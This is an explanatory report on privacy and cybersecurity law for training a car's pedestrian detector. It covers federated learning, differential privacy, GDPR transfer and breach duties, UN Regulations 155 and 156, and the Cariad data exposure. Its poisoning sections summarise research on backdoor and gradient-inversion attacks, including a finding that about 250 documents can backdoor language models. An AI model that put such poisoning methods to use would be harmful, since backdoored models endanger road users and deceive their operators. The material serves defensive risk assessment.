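### Federated learning

In federated learning, cars train the model on their own data and send back changes to the model instead of clips. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*:

1. The server sends the current parameters, *w*, to a selection of cars.
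2. Each car *k* trains the model briefly on its own *n*ₖ examples.
3. The car subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, its update Δₖ.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to cars with more examples, and starts again with the result:

w_new = w + Σ (nₖ/n)·Δₖ

Here *n* is the total number of examples in the round. Suppose one car has 30 examples and its update would raise a parameter by 0.4, while another has 10 and its update would lower it by 0.4. The server raises the parameter by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2.

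Labeling is the main obstacle to training the pedestrian detector in the car, because annotators can't draw boxes on clips that never leave it. A larger model in the car could label the clips, but the detector would then learn that model's mistakes. Federated learning suits models whose labels come from the data the car records. For example, the car can compare a prediction of where a cyclist will be in three seconds with the cyclist's actual position three seconds later.

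Federated learning may not save bandwidth either. Suppose the detector has 17 million parameters and the car sends two bytes for each. One update is then 34 megabytes, whereas a week's two ten-second clips at 5 megabits a second come to 12.5 megabytes. A single training round therefore uploads as much data as almost three weeks of clips, and training takes many rounds, though each car can skip most of them. Federated learning saves bandwidth only if the alternative is to upload far more video than the invented carmaker does.

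### Can someone recover the data from an update?

The clips stay in the car, but the update is calculated from them and can reveal what they contain. In a simple case, recovery requires only division. Suppose a driver-scoring model begins by calculating

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where *x*₁ is speed and *x*₂ is brake pressure. The car trains on one example. If *g* is the gradient for *b*, meaning how strongly the error responds to a change in *b*, then the gradients for *w*₁ and *w*₂ are *g*·*x*₁ and *g*·*x*₂. A server that receives 0.02, 1.04 and 0.006 can divide the second and third numbers by the first. The car was travelling at 52 km/h with a brake pressure of 0.3.

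With many examples, the same division yields only a mixture of them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed a more general attack. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the real one. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020) showed that an attacker can recover detailed images from larger networks, and that averaging over several images does not reliably prevent this. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Zheng et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can reconstruct locations from the updates of models trained on people's movements.

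These attacks become harder when a car trains on many examples over many steps before it sends anything, which gives some protection against a server that follows the rules. But a dishonest server can alter the model it sends to cars. *Robbing the Fed* (2022), by Liam Fowl and colleagues, showed that small changes to the model let the server recover exact copies of users' data from the updates, even with large batches.

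### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the cars' updates without access to any individual update. Suppose the updates from cars A, B and C are 5, −2 and 4. Each pair of cars first agrees on a secret random number: 17 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 25 for B and C. One car in each pair adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Car | Calculation | Sent to the server |
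|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 17 + 40 | 62 |
| B | −2 − 17 + 25 | 6 |
| C | 4 − 40 − 25 | −61 |

The server adds 62, 6 and −61 and gets 7, which is the sum of the real updates. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked number looks completely random.

Cars lose their connection in tunnels and garages, and a car that drops out would leave its masks in the total. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that solves this by spreading pieces of each secret among the participants, so that those still connected can help remove the masks. With about 16,000 participants and 17 million numbers each, the protocol sent 1.98 times as much data as unprotected updates. At that ratio, the detector's 34 megabytes would become about 67.

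Secure aggregation still lets the server see the sum of the cars' updates. If a dishonest operator fills a round with fake cars and only one real one, it can subtract the fake updates from the sum to isolate the real car's update. Secure aggregation also doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one contribution. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed it in 2006. A randomised training procedure *M* satisfies it if

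Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit, such as one car's data, and for every set *S* of possible results. *M(D)* is the model that comes out of training on *D*. *S* might be all models with an unusually low error on a particular clip. Pr is the probability, which arises from randomness in the training. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in the number of participants. Because *D* and *D′* can swap places, the limit works in both directions.

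With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a result has a 1% chance without a woman's data, it has at most a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. The same limit applies to membership inference, so an attacker who accepts false alarms on 1% of outside clips can find at most about 2.7% of the clips that were in the training set. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,980, which puts the limit for that attacker above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out finding every training clip. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, so a model with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack, but this needs to be tested.

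The usual method shrinks any contribution above a maximum size, then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. Martín Abadi and colleagues developed it for neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In a fleet, the server can shrink each car's update, add the updates together and then add noise to the total.

When the server adds the noise, the amount doesn't depend on the number of cars, so averages over larger fleets are more accurate. If the noise in the sum has a typical size of 1, the noise in the average is 0.01 for 100 cars and 0.0001 for 10,000. But the owner has to trust the server to add the noise. Under local differential privacy, each car adds its own noise before sending anything. The average over 10,000 cars then contains noise of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times as much. As a compromise, each car can add a small share of the noise and use secure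 aggregation, so that the server sees only the noisy sum.

The definition closely resembles the EDPB's draft test for models, which compares the trained model with one trained without the person's data. A small ε would therefore be good evidence that a model is anonymous, although the GDPR doesn't specify how small ε has to be.

### Clip, trip or vehicle?

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless the carmaker says what unit of data it protects. If it protects single clips with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor for two clips from the same car is e², or about 7.4. Each of the hypothetical carmaker's cars sends 104 clips a year, and the factor for all of them together is e^104, a 46-digit number, so the guarantee is worthless to the owner.

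Protecting whole trips is better, but it still hides habits poorly. Someone who drives from home to work every morning contributes about 200 such trips a year, and even if one is hidden, the model can learn the route from the other 199. Only a guarantee for the whole vehicle covers everything the car contributed. That guarantee also has to cover repeated training, because each new model released from the same data uses up more of the privacy budget, the total ε that the carmaker allows.

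Even a vehicle-level guarantee doesn't fully cover pedestrians. A woman who lives beside a busy crossing may appear in clips from fifty cars, and removing one car's data leaves her in clips from the other forty-nine. To protect her, the carmaker would have to limit all the clips that show her, which would require recognising her across cars. A cautious carmaker would protect owners with the vehicle-level guarantee and everyone else by altering images early.

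### How well do these methods work on driving data?

In 2025, Pape and colleagues described the AUTOPSY project, which combined federated learning for insurance with local differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. They report that this protected drivers' data without compromising the model's accuracy. But the demonstrator they built handled searches for nearby restaurants and fuel stations, so carmakers can't learn much from it about training on braking data, and even less about training on video.

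Street images are a harder test for federated training. Lidia Fantauzzo and colleagues (2022) simulated federated training of segmentation models in *FedDrive*, with fewer than 150 clients for each dataset. Accuracy fell when the clients' images came from different conditions, such as different towns or weather. Letting each client keep some statistics about its own images recovered part of the lost accuracy. Images also differ between cars in real fleets, which drive in different places and weather.

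Noise can reduce accuracy much more. Soham De and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures, at ε = 8. Ordinary training reaches about 95%. On the larger ImageNet collection, they started with a model trained on other pictures and applied differential privacy only when fine-tuning it. This gave 86.7% accuracy at the same ε, about four percentage points below the best result without privacy at that time. They protected individual images, so protecting all of a vehicle's data would reduce accuracy further.

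A large fleet can make up for some of this. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2018), McMahan and colleagues trained a language model with privacy protection for each user on posts by about 760,000 people, and lost almost no accuracy. The invented carmaker has only 100,000 cars and a harder task. It could train its detector on staged scenes and volunteers' footage first, and use customers' data only for the final adjustment. None of these experiments tested a camera model with vehicle-level privacy and secure aggregation on a fleet of that size, so the carmaker should expect to lose some accuracy and measure how much.

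### Why federated learning is still subject to the GDPR

Training a model in the car counts as processing personal data, even if the clips never reach the carmaker's servers. The carmaker decides why and how the training happens, and a company can be a controller without seeing the data, as the *Fashion ID* ruling showed. The carmaker therefore still needs a legal basis and still has to inform people.

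Sending a model update calculated from stored clips out of the vehicle needs consent under the ePrivacy Directive. The EDPB's 2024 guidelines on Article 5(3) treat sending the results of local processing over the network as access to information stored on the device.

The model updates may be personal data too, because the server's operator can see which car sent each one and could try to reconstruct that car's training examples. Secure aggregation and differential privacy reduce this risk. The finished model needs the same assessment as any other model.

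Federated learning makes compliance easier. It reduces what a data breach at the carmaker could expose, and it is the kind of measure companies should consider under GDPR Article 25. It could also help the carmaker in the balancing test for legitimate interest.

### Poisoned updates

Secure aggregation hides attacks along with individual contributions, because the server receives only the sum, which doesn't show which car altered it. If a hacked car uploads a falsified clip instead, an engineer can look at it, remove it and check what else that car sent.

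*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2020) shows that a single attacker could plant a backdoor in the shared model in one round of training. The attacker trains a model that behaves normally except on inputs he has chosen, then multiplies his update so that it survives the averaging. In a round of 1,000 cars, he would multiply it by about 1,000. The shared model could then respond to his chosen inputs every time. A pedestrian detector with such a backdoor might ignore anyone carrying a certain sign, yet pass all its ordinary tests.

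The size limit used for differential privacy helps here because it stops any one car from sending an enormous update. The server can't check the size itself under secure aggregation, but cryptographic proofs let a car show that its hidden update is within the limit. These proofs require extra computing, and they don't stop an attacker who controls many cars and keeps each car's update within the limit. A carmaker that chooses secure aggregation therefore gives up some ability to investigate attacks, which matters for its cybersecurity duties.

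### Sending EU vehicle data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. If the invented carmaker stores its Munich clips on a server in Frankfurt and a labelling firm on another continent opens them remotely, that is also a transfer. In May 2025, the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected there.

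Cars often send data straight to a foreign server, with no European company in between. The ride-hailing company Uber similarly argued that its drivers' data, which included locations, went straight to the United States. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument and fined Uber €290 million in August 2024 for sending the data there without a valid transfer tool. A carmaker with a European subsidiary that helps decide how the data is used should expect the same argument to be rejected.

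A company can use one of three main routes:

- An adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have one. For the United States, the 2023 decision covers only companies that have certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.
- Standard contractual clauses, a contract whose text the Commission has approved. The exporter must also check whether the destination's laws would undermine it, and add safeguards if they would.
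- Binding corporate rules, which cover transfers within one group of companies and need a data protection authority's approval.

Explicit consent is a possible exception, but the EDPB interprets the exceptions narrowly, so consent is a poor basis for weekly uploads from 100,000 cars.

The CJEU struck down the two predecessors of the current EU-US data transfer framework, in 2015 and 2020, because US authorities had too much access to Europeans' data. The EU's General Court upheld the current framework in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed to the CJEU. A carmaker that uses an American cloud should have standard contractual clauses ready as a fallback.

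A carmaker can safely store encrypted backups in a foreign cloud if it keeps the keys in Europe. Ordinary training, however, requires readable clips. In its 2021 recommendations on transfers, the EDPB said it could not envisage an effective technical safeguard where a cloud provider needs readable data and the local authorities have excessive powers. The carmaker would have to train in Europe rather than in such a country.

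A company could send a finished model abroad, but the GDPR's transfer rules also apply to a model that contains personal data. With federated learning, a European server could combine the vehicles' updates and add enough noise for the result to count as anonymous before it is sent abroad. The GDPR's transfer rules do not apply to anonymous telemetry, but the Data Act still requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law.

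## What does UN Regulation No. 155 require of the pipeline?

UN Regulation No. 155 is meant to protect cars, so it covers a training pipeline only where an attack on the pipeline could harm cars or expose their data. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union defines cyber security as the protection of road vehicles and their functions from threats to electrical or electronic components. The server that trains the invented carmaker's pedestrian detector isn't a vehicle component, but the regulation still matters there because 100,000 cars run the detector and the regulation's threat list includes breaches of vehicle data on back-end servers.

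### The two approvals

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS). To get one, it must show an approval authority that it has processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, and detecting and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after it, until no car of the type is in use. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer can then lose its type approvals too.

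Type approval then covers one vehicle type. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, checks the manufacturer's risk assessment on paper and tests some of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer gives it too little information to judge. For the invented carmaker, the CSMS audit might examine how it vets labelling firms in general, while type approval might examine whether the detector in this vehicle type is protected against tampering.

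The regulation lets each authority decide how to score manufacturers. Italy's transport ministry published its scoring scheme in *Methods and criteria* (2022). Its auditors spend up to five days at the manufacturer's site and score 14 items from 0 to 2. A manufacturer fails if any item scores 0. Otherwise, an average of 1.7 or more passes, an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrections and a second audit, and anything lower fails. A manufacturer can therefore pass with a score of 1 on four of the 14 items. Italy also carries out surveillance audits at least every twelve months. The ministry expects its auditors to know the regulation, cybersecurity standards and management systems, but its list of qualifications doesn't include machine learning or data protection.

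One authority may issue the certificate and another approve the car. This matters for a pipeline because an authority that approves only the car has to rely on the other's assessment of the carmaker's servers and suppliers. WP.29 confirmed in 2023 that authorities can recognise each other's certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed requiring the same authority to do both, so that it could assess the manufacturer as a whole. An earlier discussion paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities, and industry bodies presented an alternative. The question was still under review in September.

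Manufacturers can organise their evidence around ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers the standard's requirements a close match for the regulation's. Clause 7 covers how manufacturers and suppliers divide work, clause 8 covers continual monitoring, and clause 15 describes methods of threat analysis. Italy accepts the standard as a basis for evidence but doesn't require certification.

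### Suppliers and external systems

Under paragraphs 7.2.2.5 and 7.3.2, the manufacturer must identify and manage risks from its suppliers and service providers. WP.29's interpretation of the regulation, which the Italian ministry restates, gives cloud providers as an example. It doesn't mention labelling firms, but their decisions about what counts as a pedestrian can clearly affect how a car behaves. Under the Italian criteria, a manufacturer fails this item if its contracts with relevant suppliers contain no cybersecurity requirements.

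WP.29 accepts that such requirements are hard to enforce beyond a supplier's own suppliers. This is a weakness for labelling, because the firm that signs the contract may pass the work to a subcontractor, which may pass it to people working at home.

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle type, including its interactions with external systems. The assessment therefore has to include the server that receives clips and the server that sends out new models, since both exchange data with the car. A training cluster with no direct connection to any car is a less obvious case, because WP.29's interpretation limits the CSMS to processes that affect the security of vehicles. A carmaker might argue that this excludes its training cluster. That argument is weak if the cluster trains a detector that ends up in every car, but reasonable if it trains a model that calculates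 insurance scores and never leaves the cloud.

The manufacturer must also keep the assessment current. If a new version of the detector changes the car's cybersecurity, paragraph 8.1 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority, which decides whether another assessment is necessary.

### Logs, monitoring and reports

Paragraphs 5.1.1 and 7.3.7 require measures to detect and prevent attacks, and enough recorded data to investigate them. According to WP.29's interpretation, these measures can be in the car or in its surroundings, such as the back end or the mobile network. The data can be stored in a circular buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries when full.

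Suppose one car uploads a series of odd clips. Investigators need to find out whether somebody tampered with the camera, intercepted the upload or changed the files on the server. For this they need software versions, the results of signature checks and a record of who opened the files. They may also want to view the clips, but they don't need video from the rest of the fleet.

Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires carmakers to monitor continually, to include cars already on the road, and to be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs. The regulation doesn't specify which data to use or whether it must leave the car. A carmaker can therefore analyse much of it on board and send only alerts, in line with the EDPB's preference for local processing. A carmaker that cites paragraph 7.2.2.4 to justify a general archive of driving data would have to explain how the archive helps it detect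 attacks.

The duty continues until the last car of the type leaves the road, which may be decades after the type's launch. In May 2026, Germany asked WP.29's working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) what legal basis such duties have once production ends. It also asked what happens to safety duties if the manufacturer goes out of business. The second question matters in practice for a detector that needs new training data to remain effective.

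At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority, including any new kinds of attack, and confirm that its protective measures still work (paragraph 7.4.1). The authority can demand repairs and may withdraw the certificate if the report or the response is inadequate.

Approval documents must remain available for at least ten years after production of the type ends. If a carmaker builds a model for eight years, documents from the first approval must be kept for at least 18. The authority keeps the formal package, and the manufacturer keeps any additional material that it opened for inspection. This rule doesn't require a carmaker to keep raw training clips unless it opens them for inspection as evidence. It would then have to reconcile the long retention period with the GDPR's storage limits. Test reports and summary statistics would usually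 serve the inspector as well as raw clips.

### The threat list in Annex 5

Annex 5 lists threats in Part A, mitigations inside the vehicle in Part B, and mitigations outside it in Part C. A manufacturer must implement every listed mitigation that is relevant to its risks. If a listed mitigation is unsuitable or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another.

| Threat | Example from the pipeline | Listed mitigation |
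|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Abuse of privileges by staff | An engineer looks up where a former partner parks | M1: controls against insider attacks |
| 3.2 Loss of data in the cloud | An accident at the cloud provider destroys labelled clips | M4: controls for cloud computing |
| 3.3 Unauthorised internet access | An outsider opens the clip archive with a stolen password | M2: controls against unauthorised access |
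| 3.4 Unauthorised physical access | A visitor connects a USB stick to a server | M8: system design and access control |
| 3.5 Unintended sharing | An administrator makes a storage folder public | M5: controls against data breaches |
| 19.2 Access to the owner's private information | A thief copies past journeys from a car's memory | M8: system design and access control |
| 20.4 Falsified driving data | A driver lowers the recorded speeds to get cheaper insurance | M7: access control; comparison of different data sources |
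| 21.1 Deleted or altered logs | An attacker erases the traces of a false upload | M7: access control |

The back-end mitigations are short and general. For unintended sharing, M5 requires security controls that prevent data breaches, which does little more than restate the aim. Several entries refer to guidance from OWASP, a software security foundation, but the annex sets no minimum for encryption, passwords or access logs on the server. A manufacturer has to justify its choices, and the authority has to decide whether they are good enough.

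The annex's entry on falsified driving data is more specific. Suppose a car reports a steady 50 km/h, but its positions show that it covered 1,500 metres in a minute, which is 90 km/h. One of the records is wrong, and unless they are compared, an insurer's scoring model would learn from the false one. The comparison requires precise positions, which the insurer shouldn't receive, so the car should make it and send only the result. This won't stop someone who controls the comparison software, which is why the annex also calls for access control.

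### Poisoned training data

Annex 5 doesn't mention training data or learned models. The software threats it lists involve an attacker who alters code, messages, settings or stored data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds or changes training examples so that the carmaker's own training program produces a model that behaves as the attacker wants.

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated this for traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model recognised ordinary signs about as well as a model trained without those pictures, but it classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. A carmaker that tested the model only on ordinary pictures would have found nothing wrong.

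An attacker at the labelling firm could do the same. A car's owner can't choose the labels but may not need to. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Ali Shafahi and colleagues made tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures, which caused a model trained on them to misclassify a different picture chosen in advance. When they retrained only the last part of an existing network, a single altered picture could be enough.

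A large training set doesn't necessarily protect a model from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models trained on far more text. Their result may not hold for camera models. If it did, an attacker with three of the invented carmaker's cars, each sending two clips a week, could supply 250 poisoned clips in about ten months.

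Regulation No. 155 can cover poisoning without naming it. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(b) requires manufacturers to consider "other relevant threats" besides those in the annex, and paragraph 7.3.3 extends the risk assessment to "any other relevant risk". Poisoning is relevant because the model runs on the car's electronics and a backdoor in the model could cause a crash. The annex lists effects on safe operation and breaches of data integrity among the possible impacts of an attack. Its closest entry to poisoning is threat 12.3, in which someone manipulates software before an update while the update process stays intact.

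The mitigation for threat 12.3, a secure update procedure, doesn't help here. A digital signature proves that the car received the file the carmaker released, but a carmaker that unknowingly trained a poisoned model will sign that model too. The carmaker therefore has to find another mitigation under paragraph 7.3.4. It could limit how many clips from one car enter the training set, have a second firm relabel a random sample, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each clip so that later changes can be detected. To limit the clips per car, the carmaker must know which clips came from the same car, so it can't also give every clip an unrelated random code.

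It is uncertain whether an authority would insist on any of this. Paragraph 5.1.3 expressly requires it to refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a threat in Part A. For an unlisted threat, it would have to argue that the assessment wasn't exhaustive, and an auditor who knows little about machine learning may not raise the point. Adding an entry to the annex would be more reliable. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed an addition to address a different gap, the risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. It argued that those companies are the manufacturer's customers, so the rules on suppliers don't cover them.

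The regulation does not cover accidental errors in data, even when they create a danger similar to that of an attack. For example, a tired annotator might label a crouching child as a bin.

### Privacy and a wrong cross-reference

Under paragraph 1.2, the regulation does not affect national or regional data protection law. Paragraph 7.2.2.4(b) requires a manufacturer looking for attacks in vehicle data to comply with paragraph 1.3 and observe owners' and drivers' privacy rights, "particularly with respect to consent". But paragraph 1.3 of the 2025 consolidated text covers replacement parts, not privacy.

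The cause is a renumbering. In the original version, printed in Polish as *Regulamin ONZ nr 155* (Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej, 2021), paragraph 1.2 applied the regulation to certain light vehicles with automated driving functions, paragraph 1.3 protected privacy law, and paragraph 1.4 dealt with replacement parts. Paragraph 1.3 is also the privacy clause in WP.29's interpretation of the monitoring duty, which dates from the same period. Supplement 3, in force since January 2025, extended the regulation to all vehicles of category L, which includes motorcycles. It removed the separate paragraph on light vehicles and moved the next two up by one, but did not update the reference in paragraph 7.2.2.4(b).

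The error is still in the text, and the next amendment seems unlikely to remove it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records that GRVA adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. The proposal's summary lists changes to the exchange of information between authorities and to the treatment of low-risk equipment, but none to the monitoring clause. The error has little practical effect, because the clause still explicitly mentions privacy rights and paragraph 1.2 protects privacy law whether or not another paragraph refers to it.

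The reference to consent is harder to interpret, but it probably means that manufacturers must obtain consent wherever privacy law requires it. In the EU, the relevant rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which covers reading data from a car. A strict reading might require an owner's consent to all security monitoring, but then any owner could end monitoring that the same paragraph requires to be continual. The clause covers only owners and drivers, so passengers and pedestrians have to rely on the GDPR.

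### The Cariad exposure

In 2024, data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Škodas was exposed on the internet. Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, held the data, and Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* traces the exposure to a misconfiguration in two of Cariad's applications. The exposure affected only drivers who had connected their cars and signed up for online services. For 460,000 of the cars, the data included precise positions.

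A whistleblower told the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of ethical hackers, about the exposed data. The club informed Cariad on 26 November 2024 and presented the case publicly a month later. CPO Magazine's *Massive Personal and Location Data Leak Impacts Auto Giant Volkswagen’s Electric Vehicles* reports that the data had been exposed for months. The researchers used common tools that search for forgotten web addresses and files, and found a heap dump (a copy of a running program's memory) from a monitoring system. Programs often hold passwords in memory while they use them. Electrify News' *Your Car Knows Too Much* reports that the exposed information included log-in details for Amazon cloud storage, so nobody had to break into a car or defeat Amazon's own security.

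The positions showed where people went in their daily lives. One driver, the mayor of a town in Lower Saxony, found that her Volkswagen's position had been recorded every time she switched the car off (TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*). Motor1's *Electric car location data leaked* describes a mayor's trip from the town hall to a physiotherapist, as well as data on 35 Hamburg police cars and on drivers at the US air base in Ramstein. The leak mainly concerned Germany, but PPC Land's *VW software subsidiary exposes data of 800,000 electric vehicles* reports that 80,000 of the cars were in Norway and 63,000 in the United Kingdom.

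Cariad quickly closed the gap. It said it had no evidence of misuse by anyone apart from the club, but the reliability of that claim depends on how completely its servers had logged access during the preceding months. In January 2025, Złotowski (2025), a Polish member of the European Parliament, raised the matter with the European Commission in a question titled *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*. He objected to one company holding so much personal data and noted that the club had been able to match the records to owners.

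The exposure fits threats 3.3 and 3.5 in Annex 5 almost exactly. It also shows why the CSMS audit matters more for a pipeline than the type-approval tests. Those tests examine the vehicle, so they would not have found a memory dump on a monitoring server. An auditor who asked how the group supervised Cariad, and how Cariad checked its public web addresses, might have found it. Volkswagen did not necessarily breach Regulation No. 155, though. Many of the cars were probably on the road before July 2024, when the regulation became mandatory in the EU for existing types, and may not have needed approval under it.

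Collecting less data would have limited the damage, however poorly the server was secured. Electrify News reports that positions were precise to four inches for Volkswagen and Seat, but only to six miles for Audi and Škoda. (Ordinary satellite navigation isn't accurate to four inches, so that figure probably reflects the number of decimal places in the database.) If the group used the data for similar purposes across its brands, the Audi and Škoda records suggest that it didn't need to know exactly where a car was parked. Someone who trains a model of battery ageing may need to know whether a car spends its winters in Norway, but is unlikely to need locations precise enough to show which doctor its owner visits.

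### Security and breach duties under the GDPR

Articles 32 to 34 of the GDPR cover much of the same ground as Regulation No. 155, but they protect people rather than vehicles.

| | UN Regulation No. 155 | GDPR Articles 32–34 |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties protect | Vehicles, their functions and related data | Personal data, wherever a company holds it |
| Who has the duties | The manufacturer | Controllers and processors |
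| Report to the authority | At least once a year | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Notice to the people affected | No duty | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| Sanction | Loss of the certificate or type approval | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Its examples include encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing. It applies to a training cluster, a backup or an annotator's laptop even if an attack on it could never affect a car. When the data is personal, this resolves much of the uncertainty about how far Regulation No. 155 extends into the cloud. If a carmaker trains only on anonymous data, Article 32 no longer applies, but the risk of data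 poisoning remains, as do the carmaker's duties under Regulation No. 155.

A breach doesn't by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. The CJEU decided this in 2023, after hackers took data on millions of people from the Bulgarian tax agency, but it also ruled that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A company would find that difficult if it had left a password in a publicly accessible memory dump.

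Article 33 of the GDPR gives the controller 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. If the responsible Volkswagen company learned of the exposure on 26 November, it had until 29 November to notify its data protection authority. A processor has to inform the controller without undue delay, so a carmaker needs a contract with its processors and a phone number that is answered at weekends. Securing the data doesn't remove the duty to notify, because somebody may already have copied it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk. Exposing months of precise movements linked to named owners would probably meet that threshold.

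The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. An intruder who changes the labels on stored clips of recognisable people may therefore cause both a personal data breach and a cybersecurity incident. A driver who uploads falsified clips from his own car probably causes only a cybersecurity incident, because he hasn't broken the security of anyone else's data.

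Article 34 requires a company to tell people directly about a breach that puts them at high risk, unless the data was unreadable to outsiders, such as through encryption, or the company has since removed that risk. The invented carmaker could email its cars' owners, but it has no addresses for the pedestrians in its clips. If contacting people directly would take disproportionate effort, the company must make a public announcement or inform them in an equally effective way. A pedestrian who reads the announcement can't tell whether she was in the stolen footage, so encrypting the clips and altering faces before storage would protect her far better.

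## How can training data be traced from the vehicle to the model?

A carmaker needs training data lineage because it can't meet several of its duties without knowing where its clips came from, who received them and which models it trained on them. The phrase itself doesn't appear in the GDPR, the CCPA or UN Regulation No. 155.

### Which legal duties make lineage necessary?

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles in Article 5(1). For a training set, much of the evidence concerns individual clips. A carmaker that promises to delete unlabelled clips after 90 days needs an upload date for each one. If it relies on consent, Article 7(1) requires it to be able to prove that the person consented, so it needs a record of which version of the consent text an owner accepted before her car sent a clip.

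Article 30 of the GDPR requires written records of processing, which a data protection authority can ask to see. They cover purposes, recipients, transfers abroad, security measures and, where possible, deletion deadlines. But the records only have to describe data by category, so one entry for "customer footage used to train pedestrian detection" could cover ten million clips. A company can therefore comply with Article 30 and still be unable to find one owner's footage.

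Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, an owner can ask for a copy of her data and for details of why it is used, how long it is kept and who receives it. The carmaker normally has one month to answer. In January 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU ruled that people can ask who the actual recipients are, unless the company can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. In June that year, in a case about a Finnish bank, it ruled that people can also learn when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. The carmaker therefore has to record who opens a clip as well as where it sends one. Under Article 19, if it corrects or erases data, it must tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

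In California, a consumer who makes a "request to know" can ask for the specific information a business has collected about her, its sources and the purposes. The business need only name the categories of third parties that received it. The request can reach back to January 2022 if the business still holds the data. The CCPA also requires a contract with each service provider, and with each third party that buys the data or receives it for advertising. The contract must limit the recipient to specified purposes and let the business stop unauthorised use, which is hard to do if nobody knows which clips the recipient has.

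### How far does UN Regulation No. 156 trace a model?

UN Regulation No. 156 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) already requires part of the traceability chain. It applies to vehicles that permit software updates. The manufacturer must have a certificate for its software update management system, the organisation-wide process for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate is valid for at most three years. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the rules have covered new complete vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2026 if the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration.

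The regulation defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. A model's parameters are digital data, so a retrained pedestrian detector is a software update even if its code hasn't changed.

Manufacturers can identify approved software by an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Automatic emergency braking in cars falls under Regulation No. 152, so the detector would come under that regulation's RXSWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps an "auditable register" (UN, 2021) of software versions before and after an update, with checksums or hash values. It must also list the target vehicles for each update and confirm that the update suits their last known configuration. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store these numbers in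 the car must declare its software versions to the authority instead.

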